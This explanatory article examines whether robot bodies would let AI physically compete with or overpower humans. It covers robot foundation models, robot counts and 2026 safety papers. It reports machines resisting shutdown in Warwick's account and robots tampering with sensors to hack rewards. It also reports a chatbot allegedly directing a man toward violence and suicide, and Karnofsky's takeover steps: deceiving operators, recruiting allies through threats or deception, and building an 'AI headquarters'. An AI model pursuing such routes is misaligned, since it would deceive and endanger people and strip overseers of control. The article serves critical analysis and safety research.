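# AI in Robot Bodies and the Prospect of Physical Competition Between Humans and Machines

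## What it means to give an AI a body

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts on the physical world through a machine it controls, such as a factory arm, a drone, a self-driving car or a humanoid, which is a robot shaped roughly like a person, with a head, arms and usually two legs. Companies often call it "physical AI". A chess program without a body can beat any living player, but a person has to move its pieces on a wooden board. An AI that controls a robot can move the pieces itself, and if the robot is strong enough, it can also move furniture and people.

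Some researchers fear that this difference will matter a great deal once fast, intelligent machines have capable bodies. People who have already lost to machines in thinking would then have to compete with them physically too. Others reply that a dangerous AI would not need a body, or that the physical world will limit machines. The dispute depends partly on how software moves robots, where robots still fail and how many exist.

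*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as combining the bodies of classical robots, such as industrial arms, with the greater autonomy and reasoning ability of software agents, such as virtual assistants. An embodied system can hit or cut someone directly, while a software agent, having no body, can do physical damage only through a person or another machine. Perlo and colleagues also concede that the term "embodied AI" is partly a marketing technique to set recent products apart from traditional robotics.

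The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot", from a Czech term for forced labour, in his 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, before the machines themselves existed (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, *What "Safe Robot" Means*, 2026). The familiar story of a machine uprising goes back to this play, in which the robots rebel.

Researchers who study the danger today discuss misalignment and AI takeover. An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded in training only for a clear floor might throw away everything on it, including medicine. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control that people cannot win back. This could happen by force or through a gradual handover of decisions, and the term applies whether or not the AI systems have bodies.

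### How software moves a robot

For decades engineers built robot software as three stages in sequence: perception, planning and control. Suppose a robot has to move a glass from a kitchen table to the dishwasher. Perception software compares the camera images with a stored model of the glass and computes its position and orientation. Planning software searches for a path along which the arm can reach the glass without hitting anything. Control software then drives the motors to move the arm along that path. It compares the measured angle of each joint with the planned angle many times a second and corrects any difference.

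The chain lets engineers test each stage separately, and for some systems they can prove mathematically that the arm will stay within set limits. But somebody has to describe the objects and the surroundings in advance, and an error in the first stage spoils the other two. A glass of an unfamiliar shape, or one with a spoon in it, may stop the robot. This seldom matters in a car factory, because the same part arrives in the same place every time. Rachman and colleagues point out that most robots now at work are still of this generation, single-purpose units that repeat one job, such as spray-painting cars.

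Robot foundation models replace much of this chain. They are large general-purpose models trained to turn instructions and sensor data into robot movements across many tasks. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model, which takes in images and words and outputs motor commands.

The method comes from language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Perlo and colleagues describe vision-language-action models as extending this prediction to robot control. Software first cuts the camera image into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. It also converts the words of the instruction, "put the glass in the dishwasher", and often the current angles of the robot's joints into numbers. The network processes all of these together, so the word "glass" affects how it handles the patches that show a glass.

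The output is again a series of tokens, but in the simplest design these tokens stand for movements. One might stand for moving the hand a centimetre to the left, and another for closing the gripper. Developers create these tokens by dividing the range of each movement into small steps and giving each step its own token. Other designs attach a second network that produces smooth, continuous movements instead. In both cases, ordinary control software still turns the result into currents in the motors, as it did in older robots. The robot carries out a short batch of movements, the cameras supply a new image, and the cycle begins again.

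Training usually starts from a model that has already learned from text and images on the internet, which gives it a general grasp of what a glass looks like and where people put dirty ones. Developers then add recordings of robots at work, which pair what the cameras showed with the movements that followed. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), from Google DeepMind's robotics team, describes a training set that combines public text, images and video with recordings of thousands of tasks on two kinds of two-armed robot and a humanoid called Apollo. One trained model can control all three, whereas the older approach would have required engineers to write and tune much of the software separately for each.

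Many systems pair a slow reasoning model with a fast action model. The two jobs make different demands. Deciding what to pack for a journey takes broad knowledge and tolerates a pause of several seconds. Closing a gripper around a sleeve takes little knowledge but frequent correction, and a very large network may need too long for each answer. The DeepMind team divides the work in this way and gives the example of a user who asks a robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London:

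- The reasoning model, which the team calls the orchestrator, looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, with the user's permission, and draws up a plan. One line of the plan might be to put the rain jacket in the suitcase.
- The action model receives that line and splits it into pieces that each take a few seconds, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe.
- The action model either carries out each piece directly or first writes out simpler motions in words ("close the gripper") and then converts those into motor commands.
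- The orchestrator checks whether the step has succeeded and, if so, sends the next one.

The team says the written motions help because they split one hard translation, from "sort the clothes by colour" straight to motor commands, into two easier ones. The model first turns the instruction into short phrases, using what it has learned about language and images, and then turns each simple phrase into a simple movement. The phrases also let a person read what the robot is about to do.

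### Speed, touch and remote control

The glass serves to explain four further terms. Suppose that it is wet and begins to slip as the robot lifts it.

Closed-loop control continually corrects a movement by comparing its result with its aim. If a robot's sensors detect that a glass is sliding out of its hand, the controller tightens the grip and the sensors check again. Without this loop, the robot would drop the glass and still complete its planned movement.

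Latency is the delay between an event and the machine's response to it, here between the glass first slipping and the robot tightening its grip. The delay must be short, because a dropped glass falls about one centimetre in a twentieth of a second and about 30 centimetres in a quarter of a second. From table height, it reaches the floor in roughly 0.4 seconds.

Delay is the main reason some computation must run on the robot. The largest models run in data centres, and each exchange with one takes time to send the images, compute an answer and send it back. The connection can also fail. A humanoid in mid-step can't wait for a lost signal to return, as a planner can, so the software that controls its balance and grip has to run on board. Developers therefore tend to put slow reasoning in a data centre, which has room for a large model, and fast corrections on the robot. The on-board computer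 must be small and light enough for the robot to carry, and it has to share the robot's battery.

Dexterity is the ability to handle varied objects precisely with hands or grippers. A dexterous hand can hold both a thin wine glass without breaking it and a full pan without dropping it. Rachman and colleagues note that mechanical hands remain far worse at this than human hands.

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance. An operator in another building might wear a headset, see a kitchen through the robot's cameras and steer its arms to a glass. Developers use teleoperation to record training examples and sometimes to rescue a robot that is stuck. A video of a robot loading a dishwasher therefore proves little about AI unless the viewer knows whether a person or software was controlling the robot.

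### Moravec's paradox

Computers can outplay any chess grandmaster, but robots have trouble handling a glass. Tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. This pattern is called Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who described it in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

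Moravec used evolution to explain why seeing and moving are harder to build into a machine than abstract thought. The parts of the brain that handle seeing and moving embody something like a billion years of experience of the physical world. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it works only because the older machinery supports it. People notice the effort of a chess move because they are not very good at chess, but they don't notice the much larger computation behind picking up a cup. An engineer who wants a robot to pick up a cup has to build the abilities that evolution gave people.

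*Gemini Robotics* (2025), a paper from the Google DeepMind team, made a similar observation 37 years later. It lists abilities that people take for granted, such as seeing the three-dimensional structure of a room and having an intuitive sense of physics, and calls transferring AI's digital abilities to robots a significant challenge. However, the paradox is an observation and a theory to explain it, not a permanent limit. When Moravec wrote, programmers had to spell out most of a robot's knowledge. Nobody can spell out how to catch a slipping glass, but a robot foundation model can learn such things from examples.

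The internet holds an enormous amount of writing to train on but few records of what a robot's joints and fingers did during a task. Perlo and colleagues describe data as a traditional bottleneck for the field. Training robots in simulation is inexpensive, but models that work in simulation often don't work properly on real machines, a problem researchers call the "reality gap".

Ordinary use also requires more reliability than a demonstration does. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. If a chore takes 50 movements, and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, the robot will complete the chore without an error on only about 60% of its attempts. Closed-loop control lets the robot detect some errors and try again, but some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone.

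Opinion among roboticists has nonetheless changed quickly. Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, who three years ago would have said that robots would probably not arrive in daily life in Tan's lifetime. Tan now estimates that they will arrive in five to ten years. Tan works for a company that builds these models, so the forecast is not neutral, but the size of the change is still significant.

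### How many robots there are

Nearly all the robots in factories are the older, single-purpose kind. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that about five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. IFR (2026) uses the standard definition from the International Organization for Standardization, which requires a reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes of movement but does not require AI. IFR separately counts almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, most often for transport and logistics.

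Humanoids are far fewer and much harder to count. Rachman and colleagues report that makers shipped about 2,500 in 2024, and cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026 from Yano Research Institute, a Japanese market research firm. The 2024 figure is roughly consistent with data from IDC, another market research firm, which put 2025 shipments at around 18,000, up 508%, according to CGTN (2026). That implies just under 3,000 in 2024.

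Counts of humanoid robots for 2025 differ by a factor of more than two. IDC counted 18,000, while the research firm Omdia expected about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). IFR found about 7,000, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Different definitions explain at least part of the gap. IFR excludes consumer and military models and counts only robots that operate autonomously, though they need not have legs. IDC's total includes robots for entertainment and commercial performances, which made up its largest share.

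The projection of 82,000 for 2026 now looks high. Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year and expects more than 50,000 for the full year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 and expects nearly 60,000, as TechRepublic reported in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. To reach 82,000, makers would have to ship about three times as many humanoids in the second half as in the first. Bank of America estimates 90,000, but the half-year counts support the lower forecasts.

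Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids in its 2025 shipment count were not doing productive work. Research institutions had bought some, and companies were using others to generate training data. Carmakers, among the first customers, were running trials with a handful of humanoids per plant, or a few dozen at most.

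## The view that robots turn a contest of minds into a contest of force

Whatever an AI model works out today, people still control the power supply, the doors and most of the tools. Those who fear embodied AI doubt that people will keep this advantage. No single work sets out their whole argument, but their writings together supply five premises:

1. Machines will come to outthink people, in planning, science and persuasion as well as at board games.
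2. Thinking changes the world only through action. A design for a weapon harms nobody until somebody builds the weapon.
3. Today an AI's physical action mostly passes through human intermediaries, the people whom an AI without a body must persuade, pay or deceive to get something done physically. These people can refuse.
4. Capable robots remove that check, because an AI that controls them can do the work itself.
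5. Machines that act faster than people can respond leave no time to correct them.

If all five are true, people who have lost to machines in thinking can't count on physical control to protect them.

Suppose an AI's plan requires opening a switch in an electrical substation. Without a body, the AI has to find a technician and convince them to do it. The technician may ask a supervisor, put the job off for a day or call the police, and any of these gives other people a chance to discover the plan. If the AI controls a maintenance robot already working in the substation, it can open the switch without anyone's agreement.

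Speed makes the robot harder to stop. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to what they see, and in that time an arm moving at two metres a second travels half a metre. A supervisor with a stop button would be too late to prevent a sudden blow.

The argument also assumes, without stating it, that the AI pursues something people would refuse to do. Misalignment could cause this. A criminal could also hack a robot or trick its software into ignoring its safeguards, but the contest would then be between people, with one side using the machine as a weapon.

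### Moravec's forecasts and Warwick's warning

The idea is decades older than robot foundation models. Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which described the paradox about easy and hard tasks, also forecast when machines would catch up with humans. He estimated that matching a human brain would take about ten trillion computer operations a second, and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. His 1999 book, *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, predicted that general-purpose robots would have the mental power of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040.

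The computers arrived early. Supercomputers passed ten trillion operations a second soon after 2000, and graphics cards costing less than $1,000 did so in the late 2010s. Robots are late even so, evidently because they lacked more than computing power. No household robot of 2020 could cross a cluttered kitchen as reliably as a mouse, and most robots at work today still repeat a single job.

Moravec expected people to lose an economic competition with robots, which need not involve fighting. *Robot* compares the future to what happened when a land bridge formed at Panama and North American mammals displaced many of the South American ones. In a completely free market, superior robots would displace people in the same way, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Moravec thought that laws and taxes could delay this for a time and give people a comfortable retirement. Moravec was not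 much troubled by the prospect, regarding the machines as humanity's children and rightful heirs.

Kevin Warwick, then a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines would become more intelligent than people, making a takeover all but inevitable. He expected businesses to keep automating because it was profitable, and armies to give their weapons more and more autonomy because their rivals were doing so. Some machines would be able to modify themselves, and any that changed toward a "will to survive" would be more likely to resist being switched off. Selection could therefore favour machines that are hard to stop, even if nobody designed them to be hostile.

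Warwick's timing was poor. According to the publisher's description of the 1997 edition, robots would have the brain power of cats within five years. Reviewers also objected to his reasoning. John Durant, in the *New Statesman*, criticised Warwick for attributing human motives to machines, as when he suggested that the chess computer Deep Blue had deliberately let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match. Durant replied that people use machines, not the reverse. V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, in the journal *Human Physiology*, added that people could turn other machines against any that rebelled. That would help only if the other machines remained under human control, which is less certain when many robots run copies of the same model.

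### The founding papers of 2026

Two new organisations revived the argument in 2026, after robot foundation models made general-purpose robots look more plausible. Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking, who had studied the inner workings of such models, launched a nonprofit to build a field of research on their safety. They set out their reasons in the Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety*.

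Häon and Stocking's main addition is the idea of the human bottleneck. An AI without a body would have to persuade people to carry out key parts of an attack with a bomb or a biological weapon. A sufficiently capable robot could gather the components, assemble the weapon and carry it to a crowded place. Their argument doesn't require the AI to develop this aim by itself, because it covers hacking and deliberate misuse as well as misalignment.

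They also concede that handling objects has proved so difficult that today's leading AI systems would certainly find it easier to get people to act for them than to use a robot. The Physical AI Safety Institute expects this to change soon, and points to the more than $18.7 billion that companies have raised to build robot foundation models and the robots that use them. Investors are betting on a "data flywheel", in which robots record data as they work, the data improve the next model, and the better model leads to more robot sales. Their investment is weaker evidence than robots that can already do the work would be.

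The institute is most concerned about robots that do very well in tests, spread widely and then cause harm in situations that nobody tested. Ordinary clumsiness worries it less, because companies must fix it to sell their robots. Published success rates for current models are typically around 80% to 90% on controlled tests, and hardly anyone would keep a home robot that failed so often.

On-board computing could make these robots harder to correct. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can refuse a request or close an account. But a robot often has to carry its model on board because of the latency and lost connections already described, so whoever possesses the robot may be able to retrain the model and remove its safeguards.

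Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson published the second founding paper to launch Convergent Robotics, a laboratory that plans to test robot models by trying to make them misbehave. They agree with Häon and Stocking and go further in describing what could go wrong once robots become dexterous.

They begin with harm that nobody can undo. A hospital can't always restore a crushed hand the way an office can often restore a deleted file from a backup. The harm may also come well after the robot moves. Their examples include a robot that hands a knife to a toddler and an automated laboratory that makes and releases a hazardous compound. Existing safety standards deal with harm on impact, and a robot could pass the knife gently enough to satisfy any limit on speed or force.

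Another danger is that robots could alter their own hardware. A dexterous robot might reach its own sensors, wiring and stop switch, whereas a model in a data centre cannot touch its servers. Alt and colleagues connect this with reward hacking, in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a robot trained to keep the measured force of its grip low might learn to loosen the force sensor. They say such tampering is possible, depending on how engineers build the robot. At the extreme, robots could build and maintain other robots, including copies of themselves.

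Their third addition is gradual dependence on robots, which requires no sudden attack or hostile machine. Once machines do most of the physical work in an industry, owners redesign the buildings to suit the machines, as they already have in some warehouses and ports. The workers leave, and eventually few people know how to do the job, maintain the equipment or take control when something fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described part of this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Without practice, operators lose the skills they need when the automatic system breaks down.

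Alt and colleagues compare the result to cities built for cars, which planners now struggle to change after decades of construction. People might keep the legal right to switch the robots off but be unable to use it without stopping the supply of food or medicine. They also expect robots to concentrate economic power, since only very large companies can afford the factories, supply chains and repair services that a fleet needs. Automated armies, they add, could make coups easier.

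Warehouses and ports are the best evidence for this part of the case because they have already been rebuilt for robots. They do not yet show that the loss of control is permanent, since a company that wanted people back could pay to retrain them and refit the building. Whether the loss becomes permanent depends on how much that would cost once many industries rely on robots at the same time.

Alt and colleagues also answer the objection that robots need no separate study because a superintelligent language model would simply "solve" robotics later. They reply that robotics is many problems, since acting in a kitchen, a mine and an operating theatre takes different abilities. Models will acquire these abilities over time, as companies deploy and train them in the real world, and during that period people can still choose what kinds of robot they want. This answer is hard to reconcile with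 the fear that machines will leave no time for correction. If physical skill spreads industry by industry, people should have years to notice problems, though a single robot could still move too fast for the person beside it to react.

Both papers also launch organisations that need money or collaborators, so their authors have an interest in presenting the problem as urgent and neglected. The institute says that, to its knowledge, dedicated funding for the safety of robot foundation models "rounds to zero".

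### The Miami airport case

Häon and Stocking illustrate the human bottleneck with a lawsuit. On 4 March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google in federal court in San Jose, California, over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida. The suit alleges wrongful death and product liability, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*.

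Jonathan Gavalas began using Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025, at first for everyday tasks such as writing. According to a lawsuit, he came to believe that the chatbot was conscious, was his wife and needed to be freed. On 29 September he went, armed with knives, to a storage area near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). The robot was to serve as Gemini's body. Gemini's messages had allegedly instructed him to stage a "catastrophic accident" and leave no witnesses.

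The Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the companies and locations in the messages were real, but no truck came. Beck's *When A.I. Helps Kill* recounts that when Gavalas reported this, Gemini allegedly replied that the Department of Homeland Security was watching him and called the mission off. On 1 October he returned to the building to fetch a medical mannequin, but left when the door code he had been given did not work. He died by suicide the next day. His father alleges that Gemini encouraged him to do so.

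Google says in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini made clear it was an AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. A Google representative told the Miami Herald that the conversation was fantasy role-playing. But the suit quotes an exchange in which Gavalas asked whether it was role-play and Gemini answered no.

The Wall Street Journal reviewed chat transcripts for an article that To Vima republished as *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself*. The transcripts lend some support to Google's account. Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was a language model engaged in fiction, and it sometimes tried to end the conversation, but the story then resumed.

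In May 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the complaint is really about the chatbot's output and that applying product liability law to ideas would raise difficult free speech questions under the First Amendment, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). The judge had not ruled on the motion when Beck wrote, and the allegations remain unproven.

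The Physical AI Safety Institute argues that if the AI had controlled a robot, the human bottleneck would not have stopped it from doing harm. The details of the case fit this argument poorly, because Gavalas did not refuse. He drove, armed, for about 90 minutes to the place the chatbot had named. Legal Newsline's *Lawsuit* quotes the complaint, in which his family's lawyers say that the only thing that prevented the attack "was that no truck appeared". On their account, the human check had already failed, and the driver and any witnesses were safe only because the truck was imaginary. For the same reason, a robot sent to that address would not have found a truck either.

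The AI also would not have needed weeks of conversation to get a robot to cooperate, and the robot would have had no fear or second thoughts. At one point, the suit alleges, Gemini claimed to have traced a licence plate and warned Gavalas that the people in the car had followed him home. A robot controlled by the same model might have acted on that delusion and attacked whoever was in the car. This is conjecture, because nobody knows how the model would have behaved with a robot to control.

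It is also unclear whether the plot would have existed without Gavalas. Häon and Stocking acknowledge that the apparent goal arose in a long exchange with one person, and that they know of no evidence that current language models pursue such goals unprompted. They add that home robots will also have long relationships with their owners and will presumably need to remember them, so similar stories could develop with robots. If the allegations are true, conversation led to the one death in the case, and no robot was involved.

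### Would a body make AI more intelligent?

Both founding papers raise the more speculative possibility that a body would improve an AI's thinking in general, as well as enabling it to act. This is a version of the embodiment hypothesis, the idea that intelligence develops through sensing and moving in the physical world. Häon and Stocking cite a 2005 paper by the psychologist Linda Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser, who drew lessons for AI from how babies learn.

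A baby who pushes a cup off a table sees what the push did and can try a gentler one next time. A system that only watches videos of falling cups can't test what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Experiments like the baby's may be one reason children learn from far fewer examples than AI models need. An AI that learned this way might understand cause and effect better and apply that understanding to unrelated problems. Alt and colleagues suggest that training on large amounts of physical experience could produce a sudden jump in ability, including on non-physical tasks.

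The institute also offers a more modest version, in which bodies matter only indirectly. Robot data are scarce and a robot's mistakes are expensive, so companies have a strong reason to invent methods that learn from few examples and keep learning on the job. Those methods could then improve other AI systems, even if having a body is not special in itself.

The main reply is that AI has made its greatest advances without a body. The most capable models of 2026 learned mainly from text, computer code and images, and they excel at mathematics and programming. Alt and colleagues accept that language models have some internal model of the world and can draw up high-level plans for robots, but answer that these models still lack spatial reasoning and intuitive physics. This shows at most that physical skills require physical training. The stronger claim depends on physical training also improving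 other kinds of thinking, which these shortcomings do not show.

Alt and colleagues say they would change their minds if strong physical skills and an understanding of the physical world emerged in a model trained only on text. A more direct test would be to train two models with the same computing power, one with a large share of robot experience in its training and one with none, and compare them on unrelated problems such as proofs or legal reasoning. If the model with robot experience did no better, the hypothesis would lose most of its importance for AI. That result would not affect the five premises, since machines without bodies could come to outthink people and acquire robots afterwards.

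### Which premises are open to evidence

The premise that thinking changes the world only through action is almost true by definition if "action" includes talking to people. Evidence can support or weaken the other four premises.

Researchers already compare machines with human experts in mathematics and programming. It is harder to compare how well machines and people carry out long plans that opponents are trying to defeat, a skill that matters more in a struggle for control.

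Experimenters could also measure how much human intermediaries restrain an AI by counting how often people carry out, refuse or report a harmless request that stands in for a dangerous one. The Miami case, even if every allegation is true, shows only that one vulnerable man did not refuse. If most people comply, robots would remove only a weak check on AI.

Whether robots remove the check depends on which jobs they can finish without help and how many of them work in places where they could do serious damage. The institute itself says that people are still the easier route for an AI. Testing the premise about speed requires measuring how quickly a robot can hurt somebody compared with how quickly a person or a safety system can stop it, and how long it takes to halt a whole fleet. Halting a fleet could be slow, since Alt and colleagues point out that shutting robots down may require visits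 to many warehouses, hospitals and homes.

The unstated assumption about goals is the hardest to test. An experiment can reveal that a robot's model pursues a goal its developers did not intend, but finding no such goal is weaker evidence that none exists, because the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Alt and colleagues expect robot models to learn to recognise simulated surroundings, so they plan to test on real robots from the start.

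## The view that a dangerous AI needs no body of its own

The Physical AI Safety Institute concedes that people would be easier for today's AI systems to use than robots. Some researchers think an AI might take over the world by using the people, money and computers it could reach through the internet, even if every robot were still clumsy.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly confining everyone. He assumes that AI systems with roughly human skill at research and planning are working together against people, and considers whether they could win. He leaves aside why they would want to, so the essay is not evidence that such an attack is likely.

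### Strength in numbers

Earlier writers, notably the philosopher Nick Bostrom, worried about AI far more intelligent than any person. Karnofsky argues that human-level AI would be dangerous enough if there were a great deal of it. He takes his method from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing it would take to train and run an AI able to transform the economy. He assumes that such a system arrives around 2036 and can do anything a person can do from a computer:

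- Training the system takes 10^30 operations.
- Running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second, ten times Moravec's estimate for a human brain.
- Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years.

The computing power used to create the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That number equals roughly 6% of the world's working-age population and is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one, so Karnofsky thinks their number could soon reach billions. The estimate depends heavily on his assumptions. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, the first generation would be 30 million copies.

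Calculating the size of this population is easier than putting it to work. At 2021 prices, 10^30 operations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output, so computing has to become much cheaper or a government has to pay. An employer who suddenly gained a million workers would also have to find them useful tasks and keep them from getting in each other's way. Research often earns nothing until a product has been manufactured, tested and approved by regulators, which commonly takes more than ten years for a new drug. By then, rivals would probably have similar AI.

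Software and financial trading avoid most of these delays, and some copies could supervise others. The objections therefore make explosive growth less certain but don't rule it out. A takeover also may not require hundreds of millions of copies. A much smaller group might succeed if it had somewhere safe to work.

### From an internet connection to machinery

Karnofsky's short answer to the question "How can AIs be dangerous without bodies?" is a comparison. Suppose that another planet held as many skilled people as Earth does, that their number was growing fast, and that they were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. People on Earth would have good reason to worry, although none of these enemies could touch anything here. An appendix to the Cold Takes essay gives a longer answer, which comes down to five steps:

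1. The AI systems make money, for example by trading on financial markets or selling the results of research.
2. They recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere offers. One such offer is that the AI systems will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better when they do.
3. The allies rent servers and buy property for them. Karnofsky calls such a site an "AI headquarters". Because people own it on paper, the authorities may find it hard to recognise the danger.
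4. From the headquarters, the AI systems run more copies of themselves and acquire machinery. They might build their own factories and robots or take control of equipment that others have built.
5. Once the headquarters is strong enough to deter an attack, as many small countries are, it can prepare to take over, with help from AI systems elsewhere.

Bodies appear only in the fourth step, and the AI systems obtain them with money and helpers they already have.

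People could switch off the servers, and Karnofsky agrees that this would make a takeover harder, which is why the headquarters matters so much in his account. Until the AI systems had one, they would mostly behave well and wait, much as a discontented population avoids hopeless uprisings. They might also deceive the company that runs them into thinking its servers were doing ordinary work.

Governments could make this easier without meaning to. A state that saw AI as vital to its security might build protected sites for it, each with its own power supply and few outside inspectors. The AI systems would then have their headquarters without recruiting anyone.

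Karnofsky argues that keeping the number of AI systems small would not remove the danger. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes a world with few AI systems as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". In such a world, most computers would be available for an escaped AI to rent or break into.

Karnofsky calls the appendix speculative and does not want the argument to depend on any particular route. But every route requires people to help the AI or fail to notice what it is doing, and the essay has no data on how often either would happen.

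### A few helpers instead of millions of copies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, assume a much more capable opponent. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligent AI, one better than people at nearly every mental task, would probably wipe out humanity. They discuss the question of bodies in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the book's online supplement.

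They first argue that an AI could get people to act for it by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or simply by asking, and they point out that crime bosses have run their organisations from prison. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which tended to flatter its users, many of them demanded it back, although the model had not tried to gather supporters. In another example, text from a language model drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist.

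These examples only partly support the claim. A jailed crime boss usually has an organisation and a reputation from before the arrest, whereas an AI would have to start from nothing. The GPT-4o users asked a company to restore a product, which was legal and required no sacrifice. The parade shows that false information can get a crowd to act, but nobody in the crowd was knowingly working for an AI.

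Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a sufficiently intelligent AI could make good use of robots that others had built, because software holds today's robots back more than hardware does. It might gain control by hacking them or deceiving the people in charge, but it might not need to, because companies may choose to put AI in control of whole fleets. The longer it takes to build a superintelligence, the more robots there will be for it to use.

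They also think it plausible that a superintelligence would need no robots, only a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory. This claim goes much further than Karnofsky's and is harder to test. It assumes that an AI could plan difficult laboratory work almost without error and direct people to carry it out. How far intelligence can replace practical experiment is disputed.

### AI agents that already hire people

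AI agents can already recruit people to do physical work for them. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents with real money, started with vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven of them, in the offices of AI companies and related firms. AI agents chose the stock, suppliers and prices, and could pay Andon's staff to refill the machines.

In 2026 the company moved on to shops with employees. It leased a storefront in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna decided that the shop needed someone there every day. Good Morning America reported that Luna advertised on Indeed, invited 20 candidates to phone interviews and offered jobs to a handful of them, sometimes during the call. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two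 full-time workers.

An AI agent called Mona has managed a café in Stockholm since April. It arranged the electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits and advertised for staff, according to the Associated Press' *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026). It directs the baristas by text message, often outside their working hours.

Both agents have been poor managers. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissal only after Andon's staff told it to look up its own rules, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins for a tiny café, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November the café was making fewer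 than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's computing cost at least as much as the café took in. Agents like these would struggle to run a secret plan for months, though a stronger model might do better.

Andon Labs legally employs the workers at the San Francisco shop and guarantees their pay. The workers' willingness to follow Luna's instructions is therefore weak evidence about whether people would work for an AI with no company behind it.

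RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, comes closer to testing that. People list their skills and location, and an AI agent can post a task through a software connection and pay when someone completes it. The site was probably a joke, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. It now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. An agent helping to run a convention used it to get a person to deliver beer when supplies ran low, according to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks*.

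Semafor also reported more than 11,000 job advertisements, which is probably misleading. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every public listing on 20 February and found 303. These listings offered 12,049 places in total, since one advertisement might seek 500 people, and the site's home page showed the same total for "bounties" (paid tasks).

The median pay was $25 per worker, and only 14 listings required someone to be at a particular location. Requesters had filled fewer than 3% of the openings. A reporter who tried the site earned nothing (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman and didn't make a single cent*, 2026).

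It is hard to tell how many of the requesters were AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings came through software connections, but people can use those too. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, saying "I need a body", and received 31 applications. The site labelled 300 of the 303 requesters as human, including all those that used a software connection, so workers could not reliably tell who was hiring them.

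A later and larger audit, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), examined the work requested in 981 listings collected on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Two people coded each listing independently, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 779 of the listings to be real tasks. Of the 72 tasks whose requester was labelled an agent or bot, 75.0% involved physical action, compared with 44.7% of those whose requester was labelled human.

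One would expect this pattern if AI agents hire people mainly for what software can't do. But the evidence for the pattern is weak, because the 72 tasks came from only 20 displayed names and nobody had verified the labels. YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis.

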